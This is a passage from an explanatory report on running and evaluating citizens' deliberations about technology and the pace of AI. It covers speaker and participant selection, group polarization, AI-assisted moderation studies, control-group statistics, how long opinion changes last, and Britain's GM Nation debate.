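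The choice of speakers can tilt a discussion in the same way. DemocracyNext advises giving every speaker the same amount of time, but that achieves little if four out of five speakers agree. The handbook for the 2008 forum said that the experts chosen should reflect the range of expert opinion, and that participants might want to hear from ethicists, lawyers or even theologians. The five experts the organisers chose included an ethicist and specialists in law and regulation, but all were academics at American universities. Powell, Colin and colleagues point out in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (2010) that many campaign groups and other bodies outside universities were working on nanotechnology by then.

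Organisers of a panel on AI can choose speakers for their positions on pace, with at least one who wants to go faster and one who wants to slow down. This is safer than trying to copy the balance of expert opinion, because organisers would first have to decide who counts as an expert. DemocracyNext also suggests leaving time for speakers the members request, so that members can fill gaps the organisers missed.

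### Who counts as an ordinary citizen

Powell and colleagues raise the more basic objection that organisers can't reliably identify "ordinary" citizens. Three of the five authors had worked on the 2008 forum. Its organisers advertised for participants and planned to exclude anyone who worked for or had invested significantly in a business involved with the technologies, anyone with a close relative working for such a business, and anyone active in a group campaigning on the technologies. They worried that people with strong views would distort the discussion.

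The organisers received 352 applications and chose 86 people, 12 of whom dropped out. Fourteen of those chosen had said they worked for a business involved with the technologies, and one belonged to a campaign group. It seems to have been unclear whether the national or the local organisers were supposed to apply the exclusions, and some sites had so few applicants that they took everyone. About 31% of the participants had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of Americans.

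Powell and colleagues also object to the rule itself. They argue that nearly everybody has a stake in a major technology, and that people with no opinion about it are the least likely to act on their conclusions. They also suspect that 14 environmental activists would have troubled the organisers more than 14 industry employees did. Organisers of a panel on AI could easily show a similar bias by turning away members of a campaign for a pause while admitting software engineers as ordinary workers.

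The organisers acknowledged in their final report that the participants were more liberal and better educated than the general population. They maintained that citizens with good information and access to experts had produced thoughtful analysis that deserved decision-makers' attention. This is a good answer to people who think the public can't understand nanotechnology, but it doesn't address whether different citizens would have reached the same conclusions. Powell and colleagues don't know whether they would have, but suspect that poorer participants would have asked more about who gains from new technologies and who is harmed.

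Much of the trouble came from advertising for volunteers. At one site, at least half the participants came from a university's list of people willing to take part in research for pay. Organisers who use a lottery have less need to screen out activists and industry staff, because both groups are a small part of the population and few of their members will be invited. According to FIDE's guide, assemblies typically exclude only people in paid political work.

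## How discussion changes opinions and how groups distort them

Discussion can change participants' views on the pace of technological change in several ways. They may learn a fact, such as how long a safety test takes, or hear an argument that is new to them. They may hear someone whose job or health depends on the technology describe what that is like. They may also give way because everyone else at the table disagrees with them. The final questionnaire records all of these as changes of opinion, though few people would want to base a policy on views that participants adopted to fit in.

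Facts should change opinions most on topics people know little about. A review by Lindell cites studies in which participants who knew less at the start changed their opinions more. Most people know less about how fast companies are improving AI than about the chatbot on their phone, so a panel's views on the speed of research may well change more than its views on adoption.

Sharing personal experiences also had a significant impact on opinions in a study of 65 people in eight groups, cited in *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026). But it is easy to choose a one-sided set of accounts. A panel that hears from an illustrator who lost work to AI, but not from a patient waiting for a new treatment, learns how fast change can hurt people but not how delay can.

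*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes the best-known demonstration of pressure to agree, by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. They normally erred less than 1% of the time, but the error rate rose to 36.8% when the others in the room, who were working for Asch, all gave the same wrong answer. The right speed for AI is harder to judge than the length of a line, so people may yield to the group even more readily when discussing it.

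### Sunstein's law of group polarization

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned. This is group polarization. (In everyday use, "polarization" means two camps moving apart, but here a single group moves together.)

This is partly because a group can only discuss the arguments its members know. In a hypothetical example, five people discuss whether AI should develop more slowly. Each person's position is the number of arguments they know for going slower minus the number they know for going faster.

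| Member | Arguments for slower | Arguments for faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Tests take time; workers must retrain | Earlier treatments | +1 | +3 |
| Carla | Tests take time; laws lag behind | Earlier treatments | +1 | +3 |
| Dev | Workers must retrain; errors spread quickly | Rivals may overtake | +1 | +3 |
| Elif | Laws lag behind; a few firms gain power | Earlier treatments | +1 | +3 |
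| Farid | Tests take time | Earlier treatments; rivals may overtake | −1 | +3 |

Together they know five different arguments for going slower and two for going faster. If they share everything and listen to each other, everyone ends at 5 − 2 = +3. The group's average rises from +0.6 to +3, and Farid, who arrived wanting faster development, now wants a slowdown as much as everyone else, though nobody bullied him or said anything false. If a briefing had supplied three more arguments for speed, there would have been five on each side and everyone would have ended at zero. Real people weigh arguments instead of counting them, but their views can shift in the same way whenever they give some weight to what they hear.

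Sunstein also points to social influence. Someone who sees themselves as cautious about AI may take a tougher line after finding that everyone else is cautious too. He adds in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002) that people become more confident, and then more extreme, merely from learning that others agree with them.

One side may also find its case easier to argue. In research on punitive damages by Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their most generous member had wanted beforehand. It's hard to say which side would have this advantage in a debate about pace. Lost jobs are easier to picture than a treatment that arrives two years late, but the argument that China will get there first is also hard to answer.

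Sunstein worries mainly about like-minded groups, but on AI even a random group may be fairly like-minded. Given September's AP-NORC figures, a typical table of 12 Americans would have about eight people who think AI is developing too fast, three who think the speed is about right and one who thinks it is too slow. That one person would have to make most of the case for going faster, unless the briefing and the experts helped.

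### What happened in 21 deliberative polls

A team of political scientists, including the inventor of the deliberative poll, looked for group polarization and two other distortions in 21 deliberative polls on subjects from foreign policy to health care. Their data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, with 2,601 group-issue pairs. They scored every opinion from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured how each group moved.

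| Distortion | Definition | Average size | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Fall in the standard deviation (the spread) of the group's opinions | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | Movement of the group's average away from 0.5, towards the end it started nearer | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the initial average of its advantaged members | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

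A negative figure means groups moved the opposite way on average. The table gives a range for domination because "advantaged" had four definitions: men, the better educated, the better off, and people who were all three.

The typical group therefore became very slightly more uniform and slightly more moderate, and it did not move consistently towards the views of its advantaged members. Participants still changed their answers by about 0.20 on average, which is nearly one step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

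These measures show how opinions moved but not why. Suppose the men in a group start at an average of 0.80 and the women at 0.60, and the group's average rises from 0.70 to 0.75 after discussion. The researchers would record 0.05 of polarization and 0.05 of domination by men, even if a woman had made the decisive argument and everyone had found it convincing. Likewise, an average score near zero on these measures doesn't prove that people reasoned well.

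Still, the results are far from what Sunstein's law would predict. Sunstein accepts that groups in deliberative polls do not polarize systematically, and attributes this to the organisers' materials, which set out claims on each issue. In the experiments behind his law, participants had to supply the arguments themselves. The team behind the 21 polls adds that organisers assign people to groups at random, don't ask them to reach agreement, and discourage votes and shows of hands. In *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026), Kim tested the argument-pool explanation directly, using transcripts of an online deliberation among young American adults. Across 453 combinations of group and issue, a lopsided membership did not predict a lopsided set of arguments or polarization, and fewer than half of the combinations polarized.

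Other formats lack some of these protections. Members of a consensus conference have to write a joint report, which causes some homogenization, and members of a citizens' assembly vote. The evidence on deliberation in general is also much less reassuring than the evidence on deliberative polls. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, about half of which reported more polarization and half less.

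### Who changes places with whom

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured what they call opinion mixing. Mixing is greater when more pairs of participants switch order, meaning that the one who was less keen on a proposal at the start is keener at the end. Their statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch as keep it.

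The study compared participants with control groups in two Meta forums, using 71 questions from the 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and 44 from the 2023 forum on AI chatbots. The median correlation was lower among participants than in the control group in both 2022 (0.248 versus 0.296) and 2023 (0.327 versus 0.385). Participants showed more mixing than the control group on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023.

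The effect is very consistent but small. The 2022 figures are equivalent to about 38 in every 100 pairs of participants switching places, compared with 35 in the control group. For 2023, the equivalents are 34 and 31. Most of the reshuffling also happened without discussion, presumably because people don't answer the same question identically twice. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration, since people who merely drift with the group would keep their order. It could also mean that participants answered a little more erratically after hours of discussion.

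Discussion narrowed disagreement on some issues and widened it on others. Among participants in 2022, the spread of opinion shrank on 43 of 71 questions and grew on 28. In the control group, it shrank on 69.

Goyal and colleagues studied which kinds of statement went with changes of opinion in a 2021 deliberation involving 38 American colleges and universities. The 617 participants discussed elections, climate policy and the economy in 116 small groups. AI models rated 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes to support the point, and added anything new to the group's discussion.

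The balance of support in a group's discussion was the strongest predictor of how its opinion moved. If the average statement was supportive in one group and neutral in another, the first group's opinion moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. This difference rose to about 2.1 points when statements scored one point higher on a five-point scale of justification. Justification had no detectable effect of its own, so it seems to have amplified whichever side a group's speakers favoured. Novelty made no detectable difference. Members who said nothing on an issue also moved with the speakers, by about 1.2 points.

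These are correlations, and this deliberation had no control group. The briefing might have persuaded people before they spoke, in which case their supportive statements would result from their changed opinions rather than cause them. It might also have persuaded the silent members, who received the same briefing. "Justified" also has a narrow meaning here, since a vivid story about an AI system deleting a company's files would score well, while a careful argument without an example might not.

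The finding on novelty fits poorly with the idea that people polarize because they hear arguments that are new to them. But the models measured novelty against what the group had already heard, not what each listener knew, and the briefing had listed the main arguments on both sides. A moderator could reasonably respond by asking speakers for reasons and examples, as long as both sides get the same encouragement.

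### Moderators, human and automated

Moderators are supposed to prevent a few people from taking over. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how the Stanford platform that hosted the Meta forums does this without a human moderator in each group. It manages the speaking queue and normally limits each turn to 45 seconds. Some of its prompts to silent participants mention the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least, which directly counters a lopsided set of arguments. The software doesn't offer opinions or summarise the discussion, and participants vote only on procedure, such as whether to move to the next topic.

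Gelauff and colleagues, who helped design the platform, report on a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where there were more technical problems, mostly confirmed this.

Newer systems intervene in the conversation itself, with mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member knew some things about the candidates that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling this knowledge. Groups often fail at such tasks because they keep discussing what everyone already knows. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With an AI model that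 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate, 26 of 46 did (57%). The model wasn't given the right answer, and the result was the same whether it addressed the whole group or each member privately.

However, the task had a right answer, and participants earned a bonus for choosing it unanimously. The groups with AI help were also much more likely to agree on a candidate at all. Agreement is useful in a hiring committee, but in a mini-public on the pace of technological change it could mean that the process made people's views more alike.

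*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 people on a decision that depends on values. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. One experiment compared three AI models as facilitators, and the other compared two styles of AI facilitation against having no facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although transcripts showed that participation was no more equal with one.

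The discussions were very short, and Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for shifts towards particular charities, but a shift of 5.5 points is as large as many changes of opinion that organisers would want to report. A sponsor who lets an AI model steer a debate on the pace of AI would struggle to show that the conclusions are the participants' own. Participants' satisfaction does not show whether they were steered. It is safer to use software that only manages the speaking queue and repeats arguments from the published briefing.

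### How much is due to reading and how much to talking

If people change their minds mainly by reading, a sponsor could send a briefing to thousands of people and skip the discussion. Meta's forums can't show whether reading is the main cause. Their control groups received no briefing, so the measured effects combine those of the briefing, the experts and the conversation.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, separate the effects of thinking about a policy from those of discussing it. Their final sample was 1,173 Americans, who read a short neutral account of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave their opinion. For the next seven minutes, a chatbot asked some of them about their reasoning without pushing a view, others reflected alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then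 discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three. The table shows how far people's answers moved on average, in either direction, on a seven-point scale.

| Before the discussion | Change before discussion | Change during discussion | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the chatbot | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Reflected in writing | 0.30 | not reported | 0.76 |
| Watched the video | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

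(The stages add up to more than the overall change because some people moved one way and then back.)

Discussion changed people's opinions more than reflection did, and the chatbot affected the timing of those changes more than their size. The chatbot also improved the discussions. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group on a standard index of discussion quality, which gives higher scores for giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The benefit was concentrated in groups with both supporters and opponents. These scores call for some caution because the AI model behind the chatbot produced them, though Li and colleagues checked them against another model's scores and a sample of human ratings.

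Older evidence suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues cite research by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer on citizens' juries, which found that jurors changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion. The two findings may be compatible, because jurors receive far more information than Li and colleagues' short text contains. Li and colleagues also first asked for people's opinions after they had read the text, so they missed any effect of reading it.

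Some surveys rely on reading alone, without discussion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, for example, gives people a short briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before asking what they would do. Such surveys are cheap enough to reach a large random sample, and respondents feel no pressure from other participants. But they can't question an expert or raise an argument that the organisers left out. To find out how much the reading changed people's views, organisers would also have to ask the same question of a random group who had read nothing.

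Reading balanced information doesn't necessarily bring people's views closer together either. Dan Kahan, an American legal scholar, and colleagues tested this with nanotechnology when few Americans knew much about it. Among people who received no information, cultural values made little difference to views of the risks and benefits. But among those who read a balanced account of both, people with individualist and hierarchical values tended to see more benefit, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values tended to see more risk. A fair briefing on the pace of AI could likewise widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

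Discussion may partly counteract this. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who reflected alone in writing had slightly more extreme views afterward than those who watched the video. During discussion, the gap between the group members who disagreed most narrowed, however they had prepared. This is a reason to doubt that a briefing can replace discussion, though it doesn't show that three strangers can undo a deep cultural divide by discussing facial recognition for a few minutes.

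A sponsor can test this by adding a group that reads the briefing but doesn't meet. Suppose support for slowing AI rises by 2 points among people who only answer the questionnaires, 8 among those who also read the briefing, and 11 among those who read it and then meet. Reading would account for 6 points, and the meeting, including its experts, for 3.

### What an observer can check

To detect distortions, an observer needs the questionnaires, recordings or transcripts of the discussions, and a record of which participants sat together. Most of the warning signs below also have an innocent explanation, so the comparison is as important as the sign.

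| Distortion | Warning sign | Comparison that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | Groups that began keener on a slowdown move further towards one | Evenly split groups with the same briefing; if they move just as far, the briefing or the experts are a likelier cause |
| Homogenization | Opinions within each group converge | The control group, where opinions may converge without discussion; also whether different groups converge on different answers |
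| Domination | A group moves towards where its men, graduates or richer members began | Speaking time, and whether groups with few such members move the same way |
| Lopsided arguments | Speakers raise many arguments for one side and few for the other | The list of arguments in the briefing |
| Steering by a moderator | Groups with one moderator move differently from the rest | Random assignment of moderators to groups |
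| Division by outlook | People of different political or cultural outlooks move apart | Answers collected after the reading but before the discussion |

The strongest sign of pressure to agree is that different groups converge on different answers. If one argument is better, it should persuade most groups. If half the groups settle on a pause and the other half on full speed after the same briefing, what happened within each group probably mattered more than the merits of the arguments.

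These checks work well for a deliberative poll with dozens of small groups. A 40-member assembly that divides into five tables has only five groups to compare, and its members often change tables between sessions, so an observer has to rely on recordings and on private questionnaires that members complete before each vote. If the private answers are split but the vote is nearly unanimous, some members probably went along with the group.

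## Measuring whether views changed

Suppose that on Friday 60% of a panel's members want AI to develop more slowly, and on Sunday 70% do. If the same people answered both times, the panel's answers have changed, but the discussion may not be the reason. An AI system may have caused a serious accident on Saturday. Or the first questionnaire may have started some members thinking about the subject, and they would have changed their minds even if they had stayed at home.

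Extreme answers also tend to become milder by chance, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who ticks 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 can only stay there or move down, and may well tick 8 next time if the first answer was a whim. Goyal and colleagues use the link between people's initial opinions and their later changes to measure what they call softening. Some softening happens without deliberation, as a 2021 online poll on climate and energy shows. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues scored the views of 962 participants and 661 controls from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least favourable). In the control group, each extra point on the initial score went with an extra move of about 0.11 points towards climate action. Among participants, the figure was about 0.28. Nearly two-fifths of the participants' apparent softening would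 therefore probably have happened without deliberation.

### Difference-in-differences

A control group helps because its members live through the same news and answer the same questions twice. Analysts subtract its change from the participants' change:

> Effect of the deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

One proposal at Meta's 2023 forum was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. Chang and colleagues give these average ratings for the United States, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support).

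| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| Control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.60 |

Without a control group, the organisers would have attributed a fall of almost a full point to the weekend. A fall more than a third as large also occurred among people who stayed at home.

Subtracting the control group's change can remove a lot of apparent effects. On 16 of the 36 proposals, the American participants' average changed by a statistically significant amount, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in 20. Their change differed significantly from the control group's on only four of these. Some of the other 12 changes may still be real effects, because subtracting one imprecise average from another gives an even less precise result. For instance, support for making chatbots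 as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.54 points among participants and 0.12 in the control group. The difference of 0.42 wasn't significant, but that doesn't show that the discussion had no effect.

The method assumes that participants would have changed as much as the control group did if they had stayed at home. One German proposal was to let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without the other person knowing. Participants' average rating fell from 3.16 to 3.04, while the control group's fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The difference-in-differences is therefore +0.45 and statistically significant, even though participants became slightly less favorable to the proposal. The weekend may have shielded them from a trend that affected everyone else, but it seems likelier that the control group started unusually high and drifted back. Slightly more than half of even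 the largest German effect, 1.0 points, came from a fall in the control group rather than a rise among participants. Readers therefore need the before and after averages for both groups to interpret the final figure.

### Net and gross change

An average can hide how many people changed their minds. In this invented example, 100 people say how fast AI should develop, once before a deliberation and once after.

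| Before | Slower after | Same speed after | Faster after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 42 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Same speed | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Faster | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total after** | **60** | **20** | **20** | **100** |

The totals are the same before and after, so the net change is zero. But 44 people changed their answer (the gross change), including 24 who switched between "slower" and "faster".

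Whether net or gross change matters more depends on the purpose. In *Creating informed public opinion*, an analysis of the 2008 forum on human enhancement, Cobb (2011) concentrates on net change because equal numbers of people switching in opposite directions don't affect a democratic outcome. That is reasonable if a sponsor wants to know what the public would choose. Gross change is more useful for finding out whether people reconsidered their views, but it also needs a control group, since most of the individual changes of opinion in Meta's forums happened without discussion. Asking participants whether they changed their minds is a poor substitute, because people often don't notice that they have.

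Deliberation can be informative even when the net change in views is zero. Chang and colleagues point out that opinions people keep after hearing the opposing arguments are considered judgments too. For example, an ordinary poll might show a minister that 64% of people want slower development of AI, but it couldn't show that the share stays at 64% after a fair hearing of the case for speed.

### When "don't know" disappears

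Support for a proposal can rise simply because fewer people say they don't know. At Meta's November 2025 forum on AI glasses, 319 Americans considered whether people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public. The first two columns of figures come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the forum with Meta. The last two columns exclude people who said they didn't know or didn't answer.

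| Answer | Before | After | Before, of those with a view | After, of those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 59.2% | 67.9% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| In the middle | 11.1% | 12.5% | 12.4% | 12.7% |
| Oppose | 19.0% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 18.2% |
| Don't know or no answer | 10.7% | 1.7% | | |

Support for leaving the decision to individuals rose by 8.7 points among all participants but by only 2.8 points among those with a view. If the newly decided had divided like everyone else, they would have added about six points to support without anyone changing an existing opinion. The average rating also barely moved, from 6.76 to 7.06 on the ten-point scale, and chance alone would produce a change at least that big about 16% of the time (p = 0.163). These results don't show that discussion persuaded people to leave the decision to individuals. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their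 surroundings, however, grew by more than 12 points even among people with a view.

Forming an opinion is a real change, but it differs from being persuaded. Cobb reports that the share of participants who expected the benefits of human enhancement to exceed the risks doubled from 23% to 46%, while the share with no opinion fell from 55% to 3%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting net benefits fell slightly, from about 51% to 47%.

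The same thing could easily happen with views on pace. In Pew's February survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast and 16% weren't sure. If a panel started with those figures and its unsure members then formed views in the same proportions as the rest, "too fast" would rise to 75% without anyone abandoning a previous view. Organisers can avoid this confusion by reporting separately on people who had no view at the start.

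### Other traps

The more questions an analyst tests, the more significant results chance will produce. Meta's 2023 forum tested 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about seven significant results. Chang and colleagues found 30, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions. It is harder to say which ones, especially in the United States, where four results were significant and chance would produce about two. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each country becomes 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014. Two results in Spain, one in Brazil and one in Germany clearly pass, with p-values below 0.001. Organisers can avoid much of this problem by naming their main question before the event.

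Ordinary significance tests treat participants as independent, but people in the same group hear the same stories and react to the same speakers. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation in how much people's views changed that lies between groups. With 13 people per group and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 1.6, so 520 participants provide about as much information as 325 independent people. A p-value of 0.04 would become about 0.10. Chang and colleagues used ordinary t-tests without this correction, so their weaker results deserve extra caution.

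Organisers can measure how much members influence one another by assigning people to groups at random. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* describes the basic method, which is to check whether a group's make-up predicts how its members' views change. But everyone at the event reads the same briefing and hears the same experts, so a sponsor would have to hold a second event to find out whether different experts would have produced a different result.

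**Different people before and after.** Cobb's percentages on risks and benefits come from 85 people before the forum and 68 after it. People who never completed the final questionnaire were mostly white, and they were disproportionately wealthy and well educated. If those people had distinctive views, the percentages could change just because they left. Analysts should compare only people who answered both times, and show how the others answered at the start. (In Meta's 2023 forum, participants also dropped out much more often than controls.)

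A first questionnaire can prompt people to read about the topic before the second, or to remember their earlier answers. The control group accounts for this only if its members react the same way, but people expecting a weekend of discussion have more reason to prepare. Cobb lists anticipation of the event and conversations with outsiders among the influences he couldn't measure. At Meta's 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two questionnaires. Trying a chatbot at home may have caused some of their changes of opinion.

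**Wanting to please the organiser.** Participants may give the answers they think their hosts want, particularly if the hosts have paid for an enjoyable weekend. A control group can't correct for this because its members never meet the hosts. One in five participants in the AI glasses forum agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, so some evidently thought there was a preferred answer. An independent polling firm can help by collecting anonymous answers after people have gone home.

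Another remedy is to give the comparison group something to do. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to discuss it online, deliberate alone or only receive information. Everyone in such an experiment has some contact with the organisers, so any wish to please them should affect the three groups more equally. Public discussion brought more benefits on several measures.

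### Whether changes last

*Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, notes that most evidence on changes of opinion comes from surveys taken just before and just after deliberation. One exception is the follow-up to America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed 47 proposals on five subjects in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires.

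In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) focused on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Democrats from Republicans. They scored each person's views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and asked the policy questions again in July 2020. The table shows the participants' average scores.

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
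|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall score fell by 0.27 points during the weekend, and only a third of that fall remained ten months later. This figure understates how much views changed, because a shift to the right on the economy partly offset shifts to the left elsewhere. Nearly all of the change on health care lasted, but most of the larger changes on immigration and foreign policy did not. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that, compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out".

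Stanford's own summary, *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, instead reports that the remaining differences were small but still significant compared with the control group. It comes from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory. The article is the better guide because its conclusion rests on regressions that compare the two groups directly.

The change in voting intentions seemed to last longer. In October 2020, about a year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident in their own opinions. But these figures compare where the two groups stood in October 2020, not how much each had changed. Participants had started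 out about a third of a point more liberal on the policy scale than the control group, and fewer of them had no education beyond high school. After adjusting for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues still found that participants with moderately liberal views were more likely to back Biden than their initial answers predicted. But they estimate that the change in policy views during the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the gap must have another explanation.

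Some changes of opinion have lasted better over a shorter period. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform surveyed more than 500 participants and a control group three months after a later event.

| Proposal | Before | End of the event | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people who have left prison (support) | 50% | 65% | 58% |
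| Let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility (opposition) | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries (support) | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots (support) | 57% | 64% | 64% |

Roughly half of the change on the first three proposals lasted, as did all of the change on audits. This is encouraging, but the follow-up reports only policy changes that were still significant after three months, so it can't show how many other changes disappeared.

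None of these results concerns technology. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* comes closer. It reports two follow-up surveys of participants in a July 2024 event whose topics included social media regulation.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a mini-public can still serve as a form of consultation even when its members' changes of view fade. They say its purpose is to show what people think when the issues are fresh and they have heard both sides, and that members afterwards return to their usual friends and news sources. This argument works well for a decision that a government makes once, such as whether to approve a particular product. It is weaker for the pace of AI, because a slowdown may need public support for years. A government that followed a panel's advice to impose a slowdown could find a year later that even the panel's members had gone back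 to their old views.

A sponsor can find out whether any change in views lasts by surveying both groups again after three months and after a year. The later questionnaires should repeat the original description of how fast AI was advancing, so that "slower" keeps the same meaning.

### A checklist for published results

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the organisers ask about speed itself, and say whether they meant research, release or adoption? | Treat the result as a proxy |
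| Did the same people answer both times? | Ask for the figures for those who did |
| Did a control group answer both times, and did the organisers publish its change? | Don't credit the discussion with the whole change |
| Did the participants move, rather than only the control group? | Look for a gap between the groups at the start |
| Does the change hold up among people who had a view? | Describe it as people forming opinions, not switching sides |
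| Did the organisers publish every question and name the main one in advance? | Work out how many significant results chance would produce |
| Did the analysts allow for people influencing others in their group? | Give little weight to p-values just below 0.05 |
| Is the change big enough to affect a decision? | Report that views stayed much the same, even if the change is statistically significant |
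| Did anyone ask both groups again months later? | Say what people thought at the end of the event, and claim nothing about later |

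## Results on genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and human enhancement

Some of the best-documented deliberations on new technology concern biology and medicine. Their organisers mostly asked whether a technology should go ahead and on what terms, which is closer to a question about pace than whether people like it. None of these exercises would meet every criterion on the checklist. Participants became more wary of genetically modified crops and most kinds of human enhancement, but two citizens' juries on genome editing moved towards acceptance.

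### Britain's GM Nation debate

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. That summer it sponsored a six-week public debate called GM Nation. The government pledged to take lay people's views into account, as Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues note in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006).

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), by the debate's official evaluators, describes how it worked. Anyone could attend the open meetings. About 1,000 people came to six national meetings, and councils, voluntary groups and others held more than 600 smaller ones. A feedback questionnaire, on paper and online, received 36,553 replies. The organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to ten "narrow but deep" discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks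 apart. Between meetings, members researched GM on their own and kept diaries of what they found.

Feedback forms from the debate were overwhelmingly negative about GM crops. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, reports that 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the UK and 86% were not happy to eat GM food. But the respondents were self-selected, and groups opposed to GM crops, including the National Federation of Women's Institutes, had urged their members to attend the meetings. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. An industry body claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. McCarthy reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this claim.

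The evaluators commissioned a face-to-face survey of 1,363 people straight after the debate, and these respondents were much less decided. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that some 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, while 56% said they had mixed feelings. About 40% found GM food unacceptable, less than half the share of form-fillers who were unhappy to eat it. Still, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health.

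The ten small groups are better evidence on whether learning changed people's views, because the organisers recruited ordinary members of the public and questioned them twice. Participants became more willing to believe in some benefits, especially in medicine and for developing countries, but more doubtful about the others and more worried about every commonly mentioned risk. The organisers officially concluded that attitudes hardened the more people engaged with the subject, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*.

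A sample of 77 people is too small to support that conclusion. The participants also answered the second questionnaire at the start of their second meeting, before the last discussion, so the change reflects only one discussion and two weeks of private research. Coghlan reports that most of them relied on second-hand accounts of the science, often from interested parties. Nobody gave them a balanced briefing and then checked what they had read.

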